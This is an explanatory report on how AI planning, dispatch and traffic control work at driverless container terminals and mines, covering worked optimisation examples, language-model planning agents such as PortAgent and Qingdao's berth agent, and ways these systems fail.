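# AI planning and control of driverless container terminals and mines: how it works, how it fails and how it is overseen

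## How a driverless container terminal and a driverless mine are organised

At driverless container terminals and open-pit mines, vehicles without drivers carry heavy loads over private roads, while software selects the loads, routes and timing. A terminal moves shipping containers between vessels and a storage yard, and a mine moves blasted rock from the digging face to a crusher or waste heap. The cargo and most of the suppliers differ, but the architectures are similar enough to describe together.

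Container terminals and mines suit driverless vehicles better than public roads do. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* that a mine operator controls the roads, the traffic rules and the loading points, restricts access, and can train everyone who comes in. A port operator has much the same powers within the terminal.

### From ship to stack

*Automatic Guided Vehicles System and Its Coordination Control* (2021) divides the containers passing through a terminal into three groups. Exports arrive by road or rail and leave by ship, while imports travel the other way. Transhipment containers come off one ship, wait in the yard and leave on another.

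Work on a container starts before its ship docks. The terminal operating system, the software that records every container and issues work orders, already holds the container's number and its position on the ship. The planning engine, which chooses the site's jobs, their order and the machines that do them, picks a place for the container in the yard. *Modeling a repository of modules for ports Terminals Operating System (TOS)* (2013), an older description of such software, describes separate modules for yard space and equipment. The equipment module receives its sequence from the vessel plan and splits each move into linked steps, so that a crane, a tractor and a second crane act in turn.

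On deck, lashing crews release the rods that hold the containers in place. A quay crane then lifts each container. A person may still operate the crane, but remotely. In Xinhua's *Ports get smarter with automation push*, Yang Xuan, a veteran operator at the port of Guangzhou, recalls straining to see containers from a cabin 40 metres up. Yang now works in a control room hundreds of metres from the ship.

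A vehicle should be waiting below the crane, sent by the dispatcher, the part of the planning engine that gives each vehicle its next job. Punctuality matters more than speed. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PortAgent* that early vehicles queue and clog the quay, while late ones leave the crane idle. The vehicle may be an automated guided vehicle (AGV), which is a driverless carrier that runs between quay and yard, or a driverless version of the ordinary terminal truck.

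In Port Technology International's trade journal *Port Automation Horizons* (2025), Xinxin Du of Venti Technologies, a vendor, gives one of the fuller accounts of how a driverless terminal truck works. Du describes a fleet manager that takes job orders from the terminal operating system, forecasts traffic, chooses a vehicle and a route, and sends the job to software on the truck. That software sets the truck's speed, changes lanes and steers around obstacles. It locates the truck by combining data from laser scanners, cameras, satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel counters. Du says the position is accurate to within 10 centimetres in ordinary driving and 2 centimetres under a quay crane.

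In the yard, another crane takes the box and stacks it. The crane often works with no manual control and only a remote supervisor, according to Fredrik Johanson of the crane-automation supplier ABB in the same journal. The terminal operating system records the new position, and the dispatcher gives the vehicle another job.

### From shovel to dump

The mining counterpart is the autonomous haulage system, which consists of driverless haul trucks and the software, positioning system and radio network that run them. Komatsu's FrontRunner is an example of the whole haulage cycle.

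The cycle begins when a program called Dispatch assigns trucks to loading and dumping points, and FrontRunner guides the trucks. Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* traces the pairing to 1997, when Modular, the company that created Dispatch, joined the Komatsu group. After the assignment, the fleet-management software sends the truck a route and a speed by radio. According to Engineering & Mining Journal, the truck finds its position by satellite and by dead reckoning, which estimates position from the distance and direction travelled.

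At the digging face, an operator runs the excavator from its cab, and the software guides the driverless truck to the position of the excavator's bucket. Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* describes a touch screen that shows the operator the location, direction and speed of all mobile plant in the area. The operator uses the screen to "spot" the truck, or mark where it should stand, then signals it to move in and releases it once it is full.

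On the haul road, the truck shares ramps and junctions with other trucks. The traffic controller is software that keeps them apart by granting vehicles permission to enter stretches of road. If one truck holds permission for the stretch where two roads merge, the controller withholds it from a second truck, which stops before the merge. The truck delivers ore to a crusher or waste rock to a dump, then receives its next assignment. Throughout the trip, an obstacle-detection system on the truck can slow or stop it for other vehicles.

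The two journeys pose different problems for the software. A container has a number and one correct destination, so the sequence of moves matters a great deal. One truckload of ore can usually replace another of the same grade, so the mine's problem is more about managing flow. But the mine's roads and loading points move as digging advances, so its site map needs constant correction. The site map is the digital map of roads, junctions and closed areas that the software treats as true.

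### The four layers

Both sites divide the work among four layers. The times below are orders of magnitude and vary by product.

| Layer | Receives | Sends on | Acts within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning engine, including the dispatcher | Ship plan or mine plan, machine positions, reports of finished jobs | The next job and destination for each vehicle | Hours for a plan, seconds to minutes for one job |
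| Traffic controller | Routes, vehicle positions, the site map | Permission to enter the next stretch of road | Seconds |
| Vehicle controller | Route, permission, sensor readings | Commands to steer, drive and brake; the vehicle's position, back to the layers above | Milliseconds |
| Safety functions | Stop signals, detected obstacles, fault signals, loss of contact | A command to brake or to cut the drive | Milliseconds to react, seconds to bring a vehicle to rest |

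Suppliers divide the control software differently. Open Autonomy puts traffic coordination in a separate layer beneath fleet management, so that a mine can combine products from different companies. Venti's fleet manager handles both scheduling and traffic flow. Which company's software prevents collisions may therefore vary from site to site.

How quickly a control system must react depends on its task and the truck's speed. Soha's *Phát hiện 1.700 xe tải không người lái*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Reuters and company data, gives a top speed of about 45 kilometres per hour for the electric trucks of CiDi, a Chinese supplier. At that speed a truck covers 12.5 metres every second. A traffic controller that replies over a radio link within a second or two can decide which truck crosses a junction first, but it is far too slow to stop a truck for a person 15 metres ahead, so the truck's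 onboard system has to do that.

Safety functions, such as an emergency stop, are functions whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. They operate across the other layers more than beneath them, since a stop signal may come from a sensor on the truck or from a person in the control room. In its code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, expects a machine to enter a safe state, in which a hazardous event is unlikely, when part of the system fails. It also expects the site's controls as a whole to protect people at least as well as those of a conventional mine, even after the system loses communications.

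Mistakes in the upper layers mostly cause delays, such as a queue at the crusher or an idle crane. They become dangerous when a false input passes down to machines that cannot check it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum asks mines to consider scenarios that include a failure to update survey plans and human errors that send machines into unauthorised areas. In both cases, a vehicle controller could work correctly and still carry out the wrong job.

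### Who is inside the "human-free" area

Machines may run without a driver inside the autonomous operating zone, a marked area where the site controls entry by people. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, takes a narrower definition from the international standard ISO 17757: a designated area in which machines have authority to operate in autonomous mode. In that mode, the machine performs every safety-critical function of its task without an operator, though a person may still supply the destination. This definition covers only machines, so an area can meet it while people are present.

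The regulator notes that although driverless machines have nobody aboard, people still enter the zone to inspect workplaces and machinery, service and repair the machinery, and maintain the roads. Operators of human-driven machines change shifts there, and service vehicles come and go. The excavator operator spends the whole shift within metres of driverless trucks. The Western Australian code lists fixtures that may be inside the area, such as fuel bays, crushers, workshops and crib rooms, where crews eat.

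Driverless ports also need workers on site. Lashing crews work on the ship and beside it, under the cranes. Maintainers go out to vehicles that have stopped and cannot recover, and repair crews fix damaged paving and faulty cranes. Remote assistance avoids some of these visits. Du describes a system in which a remote operator sends a stalled truck a new path or a speed limit without steering it, and says that otherwise someone would have to go out to the vehicle each time.

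Even publicity that presents these sites as empty tends to include signs that people still work there. SlashGear's *These AI-Driven Trucks Are Doing A Lot More Than Just Moving Coal* describes the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia as an operation with "zero humans", but it also quotes a manager there who praises a lane-switching scheme because it lets road repair continue while the trucks drive.

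Mixed traffic means driverless and human-driven vehicles on the same roads. Some sites avoid it by fencing off the driverless fleet. Others accept it because separate roads take space and money, and because an existing terminal can then convert a few vehicles at a time. At the Port of Felixstowe in England, for example, driverless trucks work among conventional terminal equipment and, as FleetPoint reports, receive routing instructions over a private 5G network. Sources disagree about how mature such fleets are. Du, whose company sells the trucks, reports more than a year of live driverless operation at one large port, but this does not show that fleets at other ports are equally mature. In the same issue of Port Technology International, the editor summarises an article by Portwise, a firm that advises terminals, as saying that autonomous vehicles are not yet fully deployed in daily operations.

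### What "AI" means at these sites

The term "AI planning and control" covers three kinds of software. In mathematical optimisation, the site's choices are expressed as variables, its limits as constraints and its aim as a formula, and a solver searches for the best combination of choices that the constraints allow. A learned policy is a decision rule, usually a neural network, that is trained through many rounds of trial in simulation or on recorded data and then maps each new situation directly to an action. A language-model agent is a program built around a text-generating model. It turns instructions in ordinary language into plans or code, and can run and revise what it has written.

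Many working sites use simpler methods than these. Hu and colleagues list hand-written rules such as "first come, first served" among the established ways to dispatch vehicles in ports. In mining, *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025), which proposes a learned policy, states that fixed pairings of trucks and shovels still dominate in practice.

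Language models are used mainly for planning. *PortAgent*, built by Hu and colleagues, takes a plain-language description of a terminal's road network, vehicles, tasks and local rules, and writes an optimisation model and the code to solve it. In their tests it succeeded in 86.67 to 100 per cent of attempts on unfamiliar scenarios and took 83 seconds on average. Its automatic checker looks for code that fails to run, so it could miss code that runs but misstates the terminal's rules. *Sim2Schedule* (2026) uses a language model, guided by a simulator, to schedule work in open-pit mines, and neither system uses a language model to drive trucks.

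### How many sites and vehicles there are

China publishes the largest official count of automated terminals. The Ministry of Transport counted 52 automated ports in late 2024. By the end of 2025 there were 60, of which only 30 handle containers, according to vice minister Li Xinghu in Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026). The rest include ore and coal terminals, so the 30 is not comparable with the earlier 52. An automated terminal is also not necessarily unmanned. The ministry's head of water transport, Yang Huaxiong, expects more than 90 automated terminals by the end of the current five-year plan in 2030, with core operations running essentially without people on site, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨我国已经建成自动化码头60座 设备控制系统等打破国外技术垄断* (2026). That target suggests that some of the present 60 still need people on site for core operations.

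In July 2026 Felixstowe announced a third order with the Chinese supplier Westwell, which takes the port's fleet to 100 trucks. Westwell's chairman speaks of 100 trucks "in operation", but some of them may only be on order.

Most mining figures come from the companies that sell the systems. Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026) reports that Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th ultra-class truck, with a 290-tonne payload, at Nevada Gold Mines in April 2026. CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 sites in July. In August it gave a total of over 1,900, which *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) identifies as cumulative shipments. Its rival EACON claims over 2,500 trucks "automated" in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (EACON Mining Technology,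 2026). In October EACON announced more than 1,500 installations on battery-electric trucks, according to *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026). Yimin has had 100 cabless electric trucks in service since 2025. Komatsu's autonomous system went on sale in 2008, so SlashGear cannot be right to call Yimin's the world's first autonomous mine transport.

Komatsu's, CiDi's and EACON's totals add up to about 5,400, but the sum means very little. Komatsu counts trucks commissioned, CiDi counts trucks shipped and EACON counts trucks converted, so the totals include any that have since retired. EACON fits its system to other makers' vehicles, so one truck can appear both in its total and in a manufacturer's, and the 2,500 presumably already includes its battery-electric installations. A truck can also be converted well before it is in full use. For example, the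 six Komatsu trucks that EACON converted for a Western Australian gold mine began driverless work in July 2026 on the day shift only. The trucks also differ in size. CiDi's models carry 60 to 100 tonnes, about a third or less of the load of Komatsu's thousandth truck.

Outside counts do not agree either. The research firm GlobalData found 3,832 autonomous haul trucks operating worldwide in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026). China had 2,108 of the 3,832. Xinhua's *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* cites an official of the China National Coal Association who put the number of autonomous vehicles in the country's open-pit coal mines alone at more than 4,000 in 2025, up from 88 in 2020. The second figure for China is about twice the first. A later count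 and a broader definition of "vehicle" might explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

The driverless share of a fleet may be the better measure of how far automation has gone. Nordqvist cites a Reuters estimate that about 10 per cent of mining trucks in China are driverless, and puts the share at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia at about 90 per cent.

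## How container moves are planned and assigned

A terminal's planning engine decides where a ship berths, when a quay crane lifts each container, which yard slot the container occupies and which vehicle carries it. It makes these decisions roughly in that order, but each affects the others. If a ship berths far from its export containers, every trip to the quay is longer, and if a crane runs ahead of schedule, its vehicles must arrive early.

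### Four linked decisions

At Shanghai Guandong International Container Terminal, the berth plan sets when each ship berths and leaves, its position along the quay and how many quay cranes will work on it, according to *SGICT Builds an Optimization* (2025). Assigning more cranes to a ship finishes it sooner and frees its berth, but leaves fewer for other ships.

Local conditions make berth, crane and timing decisions depend on one another. *Mathematical Programming-Driven Daily Berth Planning in Xiamen Port* (Zhen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the Hai-Tian terminal, which handled about 22 ships a day in the summer of 2021 with 12 berths and 22 quay cranes. The cranes run on rails and cannot pass one another or cross between the quay's northern and southern sections, so a ship's position determines which cranes can reach it. Deep-draught ships may have to wait for high tide. The only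 approach channel is closed to other traffic while the largest ships pass, so a change to one ship's timetable can delay several others.

The order of a crane's moves depends on the stowage plan, which assigns each container a place on the ship. 宋 (2026), in *AI“入港”，山东港口青岛港向智而行*, reports that at the Chinese port of Qingdao, the plan for a ship that holds 24,000 twenty-foot containers has to satisfy more than 300 hard constraints, on things like the ship's stability and the loading order. An experienced planner used to need three to five hours to make the plan, and the port's stowage program takes less than five minutes. The port also claims a 263-fold gain in efficiency, but for that the program would have to finish in about a minute.

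The main aim when stacking containers in the yard is to avoid putting one under others that will leave later, because a crane would have to move those first. According to 오마이뉴스's *전통적인 항구에 'AI 두뇌'를 탑재하면 생기는 일* (2026), a South Korean report, the software at Qingdao's automated container terminal chooses among more than 150,000 positions. An upgrade in April 2025 reportedly cut the rate of this extra handling by 5.17 per cent.

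Terminals assign vehicles last, and the crane's schedule determines when each one is needed. Chan (2022) describes this timing in *Traffic Control for Crossing Automated Guided Vehicles on Container Terminals*, a thesis that uses a simulator from the software supplier TBA Group. When a crane is unloading, any empty vehicle can take the container, but one should be under the crane by the time it finishes the lift. When a crane is loading, the containers have to arrive in a set order, so one late vehicle can hold up those behind it.

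### Why the engine plans in stages

A single model could make all four decisions together, but Chan explains that it would take too long to compute, so terminals often solve the steps separately. Shinkyu Park, who teaches engineering at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, told Arab News that twenty ships competing for berths can take their turns in about 2.4 quintillion orders, even before considering cranes, storage space or trucks.

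Planning in stages also suits the order in which information arrives. The Xiamen terminal issues its berth plan each morning for the 24 hours from noon, but a ship's stowage plan can change many times before the ship berths, because an export container arrives late or customs officers detain it. Zhen and colleagues explain that the terminal therefore fixes the berths and allocates the cranes first, then schedules the cranes' individual moves once it knows the stowage plan. A model that planned all of this together might use the berths better, but each change in the cargo could then alter the best berth plan after the port authority and shipping companies had arranged their work around the old one.

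But an early stage can settle on a plan that a later stage can only carry out badly. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating multi-equipment scheduling with accurate AGV path planning*, study terminals where AGVs drive into the yard and meet the cranes beside the stacks. There, the AGVs' routes and the order in which machines work affect each other. The model links an upper layer, which schedules quay cranes, AGVs and yard cranes to minimise energy use, with a lower layer, which plans each AGV's path, including turns and lane changes. It still simplifies by assuming that every AGV travels at a constant speed, every container is 40 feet long and each quay crane works through a fixed list of tasks.

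The engine repeats each stage as conditions change. Terminals typically redo the berth plan once or twice a day, while a dispatcher may have to choose again every time a vehicle becomes free.

### Assigning vehicles to jobs

The dispatcher's basic problem is to share out the waiting jobs among the free vehicles. It can take the form of an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let c(i,j) be the time in minutes that vehicle i needs to reach job j. Let x(i,j) equal 1 if vehicle i takes job j, and 0 if it does not. With equal numbers of vehicles and jobs, the program is:

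- **Objective:** minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i,j) · x(i,j), the total travel time of the chosen trips.
- **Vehicle constraint:** Σⱼ x(i,j) = 1 for every vehicle i, so each vehicle takes exactly one job.
- **Job constraint:** Σᵢ x(i,j) = 1 for every job j, so each job gets exactly one vehicle.
- **Whole numbers:** x(i,j) is 0 or 1, so vehicles cannot split a job.

If there are more vehicles than jobs, the vehicle constraint becomes "at most 1" and some vehicles wait.

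Suppose that three vehicles are free and three jobs are waiting, with these travel times in minutes:

| Vehicle | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A simple rule is to take the shortest available trip first. This sends A to job 1 in 2 minutes. The shortest remaining trip sends C to job 2 in 7 minutes, which leaves B with a 10-minute trip to job 3, for a total of 19 minutes. The best plan sends A to job 2, B to job 1 and C to job 3, for a total of 4 + 3 + 8 = 15 minutes. A's trip is 2 minutes longer, but this leaves job 1 for B, whose trips to the other two jobs are both long.

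The dispatcher that Chan describes takes jobs one at a time and scores every vehicle for each job by distance and travel time, with a preference for idle vehicles. A dispatcher that used only travel time would also produce a 19-minute plan if it took the jobs above in the order 1, 2, 3, but it would find the 15-minute plan if it took job 2 first. Its result would therefore depend on the order in which the jobs came up.

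This assignment problem is easy for a computer if how long each trip takes does not depend on the other trips. Twenty vehicles and 20 jobs can be paired in as many ways as Park's 20 ships can be ordered, but standard algorithms find the best pairing in a fraction of a second. At a real terminal, trips often affect each other, because two vehicles on the same road can delay each other, which is the traffic controller's problem, and a vehicle's current job determines where it will be for the next one.

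### When the objective omits what staff know

Now suppose a crew is repairing the paving on A's route to job 2. The rule that protects them is one more constraint, x(A,2) = 0. The best permitted plan sends A to job 1, B to job 2 and C to job 3, and takes 18 minutes.

If nobody enters the rule, the solver returns the 15-minute plan. The output looks normal because every job has a vehicle and the total is the lowest possible. The error is in the model, so a faster solver would not fix it. Someone who knows about the crew has to correct the model or reject the plan. Otherwise the vehicle is sent towards people, though its safety functions may still stop it in time.

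If a terminal adds a penalty to the route instead of forbidding it, the planner may still choose the unsafe plan. With a 2-minute penalty, that plan would score 17, which is still better than the safe plan's 18. A 4-minute penalty would be enough here, but not on a day when the safe alternative was 10 minutes longer. Park told Arab News that critical safety requirements must remain fixed constraints and that people should make the final decision.

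Park thinks such rules go missing because AI is good at solving problems that someone has described in data or as a formal objective, but poor at understanding "the safety criteria that experienced staff carry in their heads" and rarely write down. For example, a planner may know that a ship with hazardous cargo should not berth beside certain other vessels. These are an expert's remarks about ports in general and do not measure how often the problem occurs.

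Even written rules can be missing from a planning model, as work on the port of Xiamen shows. Ships there tie up to bollards, the posts along the quay, and rest against fenders, which cushion the hull. Safety rules limit how ships may share bollards, and a small ship should not lie partly against large fenders. Ordinary berth-planning models pack ships closely to make full use of the quay. Zhen and colleagues found that few academic studies or commercial packages covered both bollards and fenders, and that a plan that ignores them may be impossible to carry out. Moving one ship a few metres can leave its neighbours with too little space or too few bollards. The researchers therefore built the safety rules into the model instead of adjusting its plans afterwards.

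An objective can also omit something that costs the terminal money, such as idle crane time. In the 15-minute plan, B reaches job 1 after 3 minutes. If the crane there is ready after 2, it stands idle for a minute, whereas in the 18-minute plan A arrives on time. If the other jobs are not urgent and a minute of crane time is worth more than 3 minutes of vehicle time, the 18-minute plan is better even with no crew on the road.

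Such values are matters of judgement. In Xiamen, the model minimises delays to the start of berthing, while the Shanghai terminal tries to limit late departures and operating costs. These objectives could produce different plans for the same ships. When the Xiamen terminal compared the system with its manual planners, its operators gave more weight to large ships with more cargo, and government requirements or emergencies could change the weights. Park suggests that ports record how often staff override AI recommendations. If planners keep changing the same kind of assignment, the model may lack a rule or value something wrongly.

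### Stale data, infeasible plans and constant replanning

A complete model still produces bad plans if its data is old. In the example, suppose a queue on A's route to job 2 has lengthened the trip from 4 minutes to 9, but the software still uses 4. The solver chooses the plan it calculates will take 15 minutes, which actually takes 20. With the current figure, it would have chosen the 18-minute plan.

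Ships' arrival times are a common source of such errors. Under Xiamen's manual system, shipping agents emailed arrival times and cargo volumes to the planners, who had to confirm them repeatedly. The new system takes its data from the terminal operating system and an online service for customers, though Zhen and colleagues note that how quickly the systems exchange data still affects accuracy. Their model also treats every estimate as certain, which is one reason it plans only 24 hours ahead, since a plan for later days may prove impractical.

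Better forecasts can give staff more time to react. Park imagines a model that uses tracking signals to predict that a ship moving faster than usual will arrive about 10 hours early, when three ships will need the same berths. The planner would have two days' notice and could ask a vessel to slow down.

An infeasible plan is one that the machines cannot carry out. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier scheduling studies for assuming that AGVs travel in straight lines between points. Real vehicles turn and change lanes, so their paths differ from the planned ones. Susanti, Haratama and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of Automated Guided Vehicles System to Improve Container Operational Performance*, point out that a good assignment may still fail if its route is blocked. They simulated a terminal in Surabaya, Indonesia, using one method to assign vehicles and another to find their routes.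 Nine of ten runs reached the destination, and the other failed because of an obstacle it could not get round. Ten runs on a simplified map cannot give a failure rate for a working port, but they show why a dispatcher needs to check that a route is open before committing a vehicle.

Replanning fixes some of these problems but creates others. A planner at Qingdao told 宋 that a change to one ship's schedule used to mean rearranging the whole plan. Software that does the same work in seconds can change the plan too often for people and machines to follow. For example, a vehicle might turn round halfway to a job because another trip has become a minute shorter.

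Terminals can limit the disruption by keeping some decisions fixed. Ships already at the quay in Xiamen stay where they are when planners draw up the next day's schedule, and Chan's simulation does not change a vehicle's job once the dispatcher has assigned it. A more flexible method adds a penalty to the objective for every change from the previous plan. If the penalty is 3 minutes, for example, the dispatcher will not redirect a vehicle to save 2 minutes. If the penalty is too high, vehicles stay on a plan that no longer makes sense.

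### Comparing the planning methods

The choice of method depends largely on how much time is available and how often the rules change.

| Method | How it produces a plan | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Searches until it can prove that no permitted plan scores better | Proof that the plan is the best under the model | May take too long on large problems |
| Heuristic | Builds or improves a plan with shortcuts | A good plan within a short time limit | Usually no proof of how close the plan is to the best |
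| Reinforcement learning | Applies a policy trained by trial and error, usually in simulation | Quick decisions once training ends | Needs data or a realistic simulator, and may need retraining at a new site |
| Language-model agent | Turns written instructions into a model that a solver can run | Quick changes to the rules | Can misread a rule and still produce working code |

The Xiamen project used the first two methods together. The terminal operator wanted a berth plan within 10 seconds. Zhen and colleagues wrote the full problem as an integer program and solved test cases with CPLEX, a commercial solver. They then built a faster heuristic and used the CPLEX results to judge its plans. The heuristic copies the human planners' method of first allocating ships roughly to berths, then setting exact positions, times and bollards. In their comparison with manual plans on selected days, it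 reduced weighted waiting time by 15.54 per cent. This is useful evidence from a working terminal, although it comes from the team that built the system.

Other heuristics start from many candidate plans. The genetic algorithm used by Yang and colleagues repeatedly combines and alters schedules, keeping the better ones. The particle swarm method in the Surabaya study moves a group of candidate plans towards the best one found so far. Both methods can handle problems too complicated for an exact solver, but they can also end with a mediocre plan.

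Reinforcement learning does most of its computing during training. Park warns that it needs a realistic simulation of the port. That simulation can leave out the same things as a written objective. If no work crew appears on the simulated roads, the policy doesn't learn to avoid one. Developers can block forbidden choices before the policy acts, but someone still has to specify which choices are forbidden. Hu and colleagues write that a terminal with a different layout or workload has to collect its own data and retrain the policy.

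All four methods therefore depend on people to state the rules. Language-model agents are interesting mainly because they might make stating the rules easier for staff who do not write mathematics.

### PortAgent: turning plain language into a model

Hu and colleagues built PortAgent to reduce the cost of moving dispatching software from one terminal to another. It writes optimisation models from plain-language descriptions, which can include informal rules, such as a note that a certain road "can't be used today". This kind of information was missing from the work crew example.

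A single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then plays four roles in turn:

1. The knowledge retriever finds relevant formulas and sample programs in a library.
2. The modeller sets out the variables, objective and constraints.
3. The coder turns them into a Python program, which uses a conventional solver to find the routes.
4. The debugger checks and runs the program. If it fails, the debugger sends a diagnosis back to the modeller and coder, for up to three rounds.

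Hu and colleagues tested the agent on a network of 20 points and 30 AGVs. Each AGV already had its job, so the tests covered routing but not the assignment problem described above. The tests used three kinds of rule: a closed road, a low bridge that one tall vehicle could not pass under, and a compulsory stretch of route for dangerous goods. The researchers made five cases of each kind and worded each case in three ways, from everyday speech to mathematical notation, which gave 45 tests. A specialist wrote programs for the same cases to supply the correct answers.

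All 45 of the agent's programs ran, and 42 gave the right answer. In the other three, the agent had misread the rule. One program forced a vehicle's entire journey onto the dangerous-goods route, although only part of the journey had to follow it. Because all three programs ran, the debugger did not correct them, and a terminal would find this kind of failure the hardest to notice.

Removing the library cut the success rate from 93.3 to 26.7 per cent, and removing the rounds of correction cut it to 33.3 per cent. The agent did better with one sample program than with three.

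Hu and colleagues conclude that PortAgent removes the need for specialists, because the user's level of expertise made no statistically significant difference. The agent solved all 15 cases written in mathematical notation and 13 of the 15 written in everyday language. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a statistical test could easily miss a real difference with so few cases in each group. The lower score for everyday language also fits their own explanation that informal wording is easier to misread.

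The test problem was also simpler than a working terminal because its basic model adds up the lengths of the vehicles' routes but has no constraint linking one vehicle's route to another's. It therefore amounts to 30 separate shortest-route problems, and its plans could put two AGVs in the same place at the same time. The agent's average of 83 seconds is quick for rewriting a model, which would take a specialist hours or days, but it would be too slow if the agent had to write a new program for every job.

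PortAgent also adds solved cases to its library for later use. In the tests, the specialist's answers showed which cases it had solved correctly. A terminal would not normally have such answers, so a misread rule might enter the library as a good example. Someone would need to check the resulting routes against the original instruction before the program was used.

### Qingdao's Berth Planning Agent

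Qingdao Port uses an AI system for berth planning in its daily operations. People's Daily Online's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* reports that the system, called the Berth Planning Agent, entered service in November 2025. Planners previously had to combine 132 variables by hand and revise their plans several times a day. The agent analyses ship schedules, tides and other limits to produce a plan. According to 青岛早报 (2025), a local newspaper, the system also issues work orders from the plan automatically, and equipment then moves into position and checks itself.

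The results may not apply directly to container terminals, because People's Daily Online gives a ship loaded with iron ore as its example and 青岛早报 describes the agent as part of the port's dry bulk work. The word "agent" also leaves the method unclear, since 宋 describes the port's agents as applications built on a large AI model but does not explain which part of the system calculates the berths.

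Zhao Weili, who directs the automation and control centre at the port company concerned, puts the agent's "berthing accuracy" at around 80 per cent. The term in 青岛早报, 排泊正确率, means roughly the rate of correct berth placement. Neither report defines a correct placement, and there are at least three possibilities:

- **Planners left the proposed berth unchanged.** The figure would then measure acceptance, and it could rise simply because busy planners checked less carefully.
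- **The ship berthed where and when the plan said.** A sound plan would score badly in a week of storms and late arrivals.
- **The plan matched one made by staff.** The measure would count an improvement on the staff's plan as an error.

The reports also give no figure for the manual planners on the same measure, so it is unclear from the 80 per cent figure whether berth planning improved. If the figure is a share of individual ships, about one in five was placed wrongly. More than that could have needed moving, because moving one ship may displace others.

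In 宋's account from October 2026, staff generate a plan in two steps, adjust it by dragging items on the screen, and then issue it, so they can still correct the agent's mistakes before the plan takes effect. Some coverage, however, suggests that nobody makes these corrections. People's Daily Online says that an AI system, not people, managed the iron-ore carrier's berthing, and 오마이뉴스 says that people no longer do the planning.

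By then the agent was handling more than 180 rules as well as the 132 factors, and it took about a minute and a half, compared with the "seconds" in the earlier report. 宋 doesn't give a new accuracy figure or say whether the software checks planners' changes. Xiamen's system does check them, and if a planner drags a ship to a position that breaks a rule, it displays an error message before the plan goes out.

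## How haul trucks are assigned to shovels and dumps

Under fixed allocation, a haul truck returns to the same shovel all shift unless something breaks down. Under flexible allocation, the dispatcher chooses where to send the truck each time it tips a load. *Truck-Shovel Simulation Reliability Analysis with Embedded Dispatch Optimizer* (Moradi Afrapoli, Tabesh and Askari-Nasab, 2016) puts haulage and materials handling at 50 to 60 per cent of an open-pit mine's operating costs, so small improvements are worth a lot of money.

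Production rose by 10 to 15 per cent at four mines that adopted flexible allocation, including 13 per cent at the Bougainville copper mine, according to a 1993 paper by developers of Dispatch, the program that assigns Komatsu's trucks. In a later simulation of the Sungun copper mine by other researchers, the gain was 8 per cent.

### Target flows first, then single trucks

Mines with flexible allocation usually assign trucks in two stages. The planning engine sets a target flow for each route, in tonnes per hour from a shovel to the crusher or a dump. When a truck becomes free, the dispatcher gives it the job that best brings the actual flows back to their targets. Moradi Afrapoli and Askari-Nasab (2015) explain in *Open-Pit Mine Production Optimization* that the planning stage runs at the start of a shift and again when conditions in the mine change significantly, while dispatching continues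 throughout.

*A Multi Objective Multi Stage Mining Fleet Management System* describes a 1973 algorithm that combined the two stages, planning and dispatching, in a single model. The algorithm behind Dispatch comes from White and Olson's *Computer-based dispatching in mines with concurrent operating objectives* (1987, usually cited as 1986). Suppliers keep their current algorithms secret, so these early papers are still the best public account of how the commercial software works. By 2016 about 200 mines had Dispatch, according to Moradi Afrapoli and colleagues.

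White and Olson's first stage is a linear program, which resembles the integer program for container vehicles but allows fractional answers. Let Qᵢ be the hourly flow from shovel i, Rᵢ the fastest rate at which it can dig and Xᵢ the grade of its ore, meaning the share of metal in it. In simplified form, the limits are:

- 0 ≤ Qᵢ ≤ Rᵢ, so no shovel has to dig faster than it can.
- Σᵢ Qᵢ ≤ P, so the ore flows together do not exceed the processing plant's target rate P.
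- L ≤ Σᵢ XᵢQᵢ / Σᵢ Qᵢ ≤ U, so the average grade of the blend stays between a lower limit L and an upper limit U.

Within these limits, the program minimises a sum of penalties. The largest penalty is for underfeeding the plant, followed by those for reclaiming ore from a stockpile, poor ore quality and ordinary haulage. The mine can choose any values that keep this order. A companion program then finds the routes that carry these flows with the least truck capacity.

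Suppose a crusher takes 2,000 tonnes of ore an hour and needs a blend with 61 to 62 per cent iron. The north shovel digs ore with 58 per cent iron and the south shovel ore with 63 per cent, each at up to 1,500 tonnes an hour. The north shovel is closer, so its ore is cheaper to haul. The program assigns it as much of the load as the blend allows, which is 800 tonnes an hour, and takes the other 1,200 tonnes from the south shovel, giving an average of 61 per cent. If a truck carrying 200 tonnes needs 24 minutes for a round trip to the south shovel, that route needs 2.4 trucks.

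A mine cannot send 0.4 of a truck, so the dispatcher has to turn flows into trips. White and Olson's method ranks the routes by "need-time", the moment at which each one next needs a truck:

need-time = T + F × (A − R) / P

Here T is the time of the last assignment to the shovel, A is the haulage capacity allocated to the shovel by then, and R is the capacity it required. P is now the route's own target flow, and F is the route's share of the total flow into the shovel, which is 1 when each shovel has one route. If the north shovel's last assignment was at 10:00 and it has 80 tonnes more capacity than it required, its need-time is 80/800 of an hour later, at 10:06. If the south shovel's last assignment was at 10:02 and it is 120 tonnes short, its need-time is 9:56, so it is overdue and comes first.

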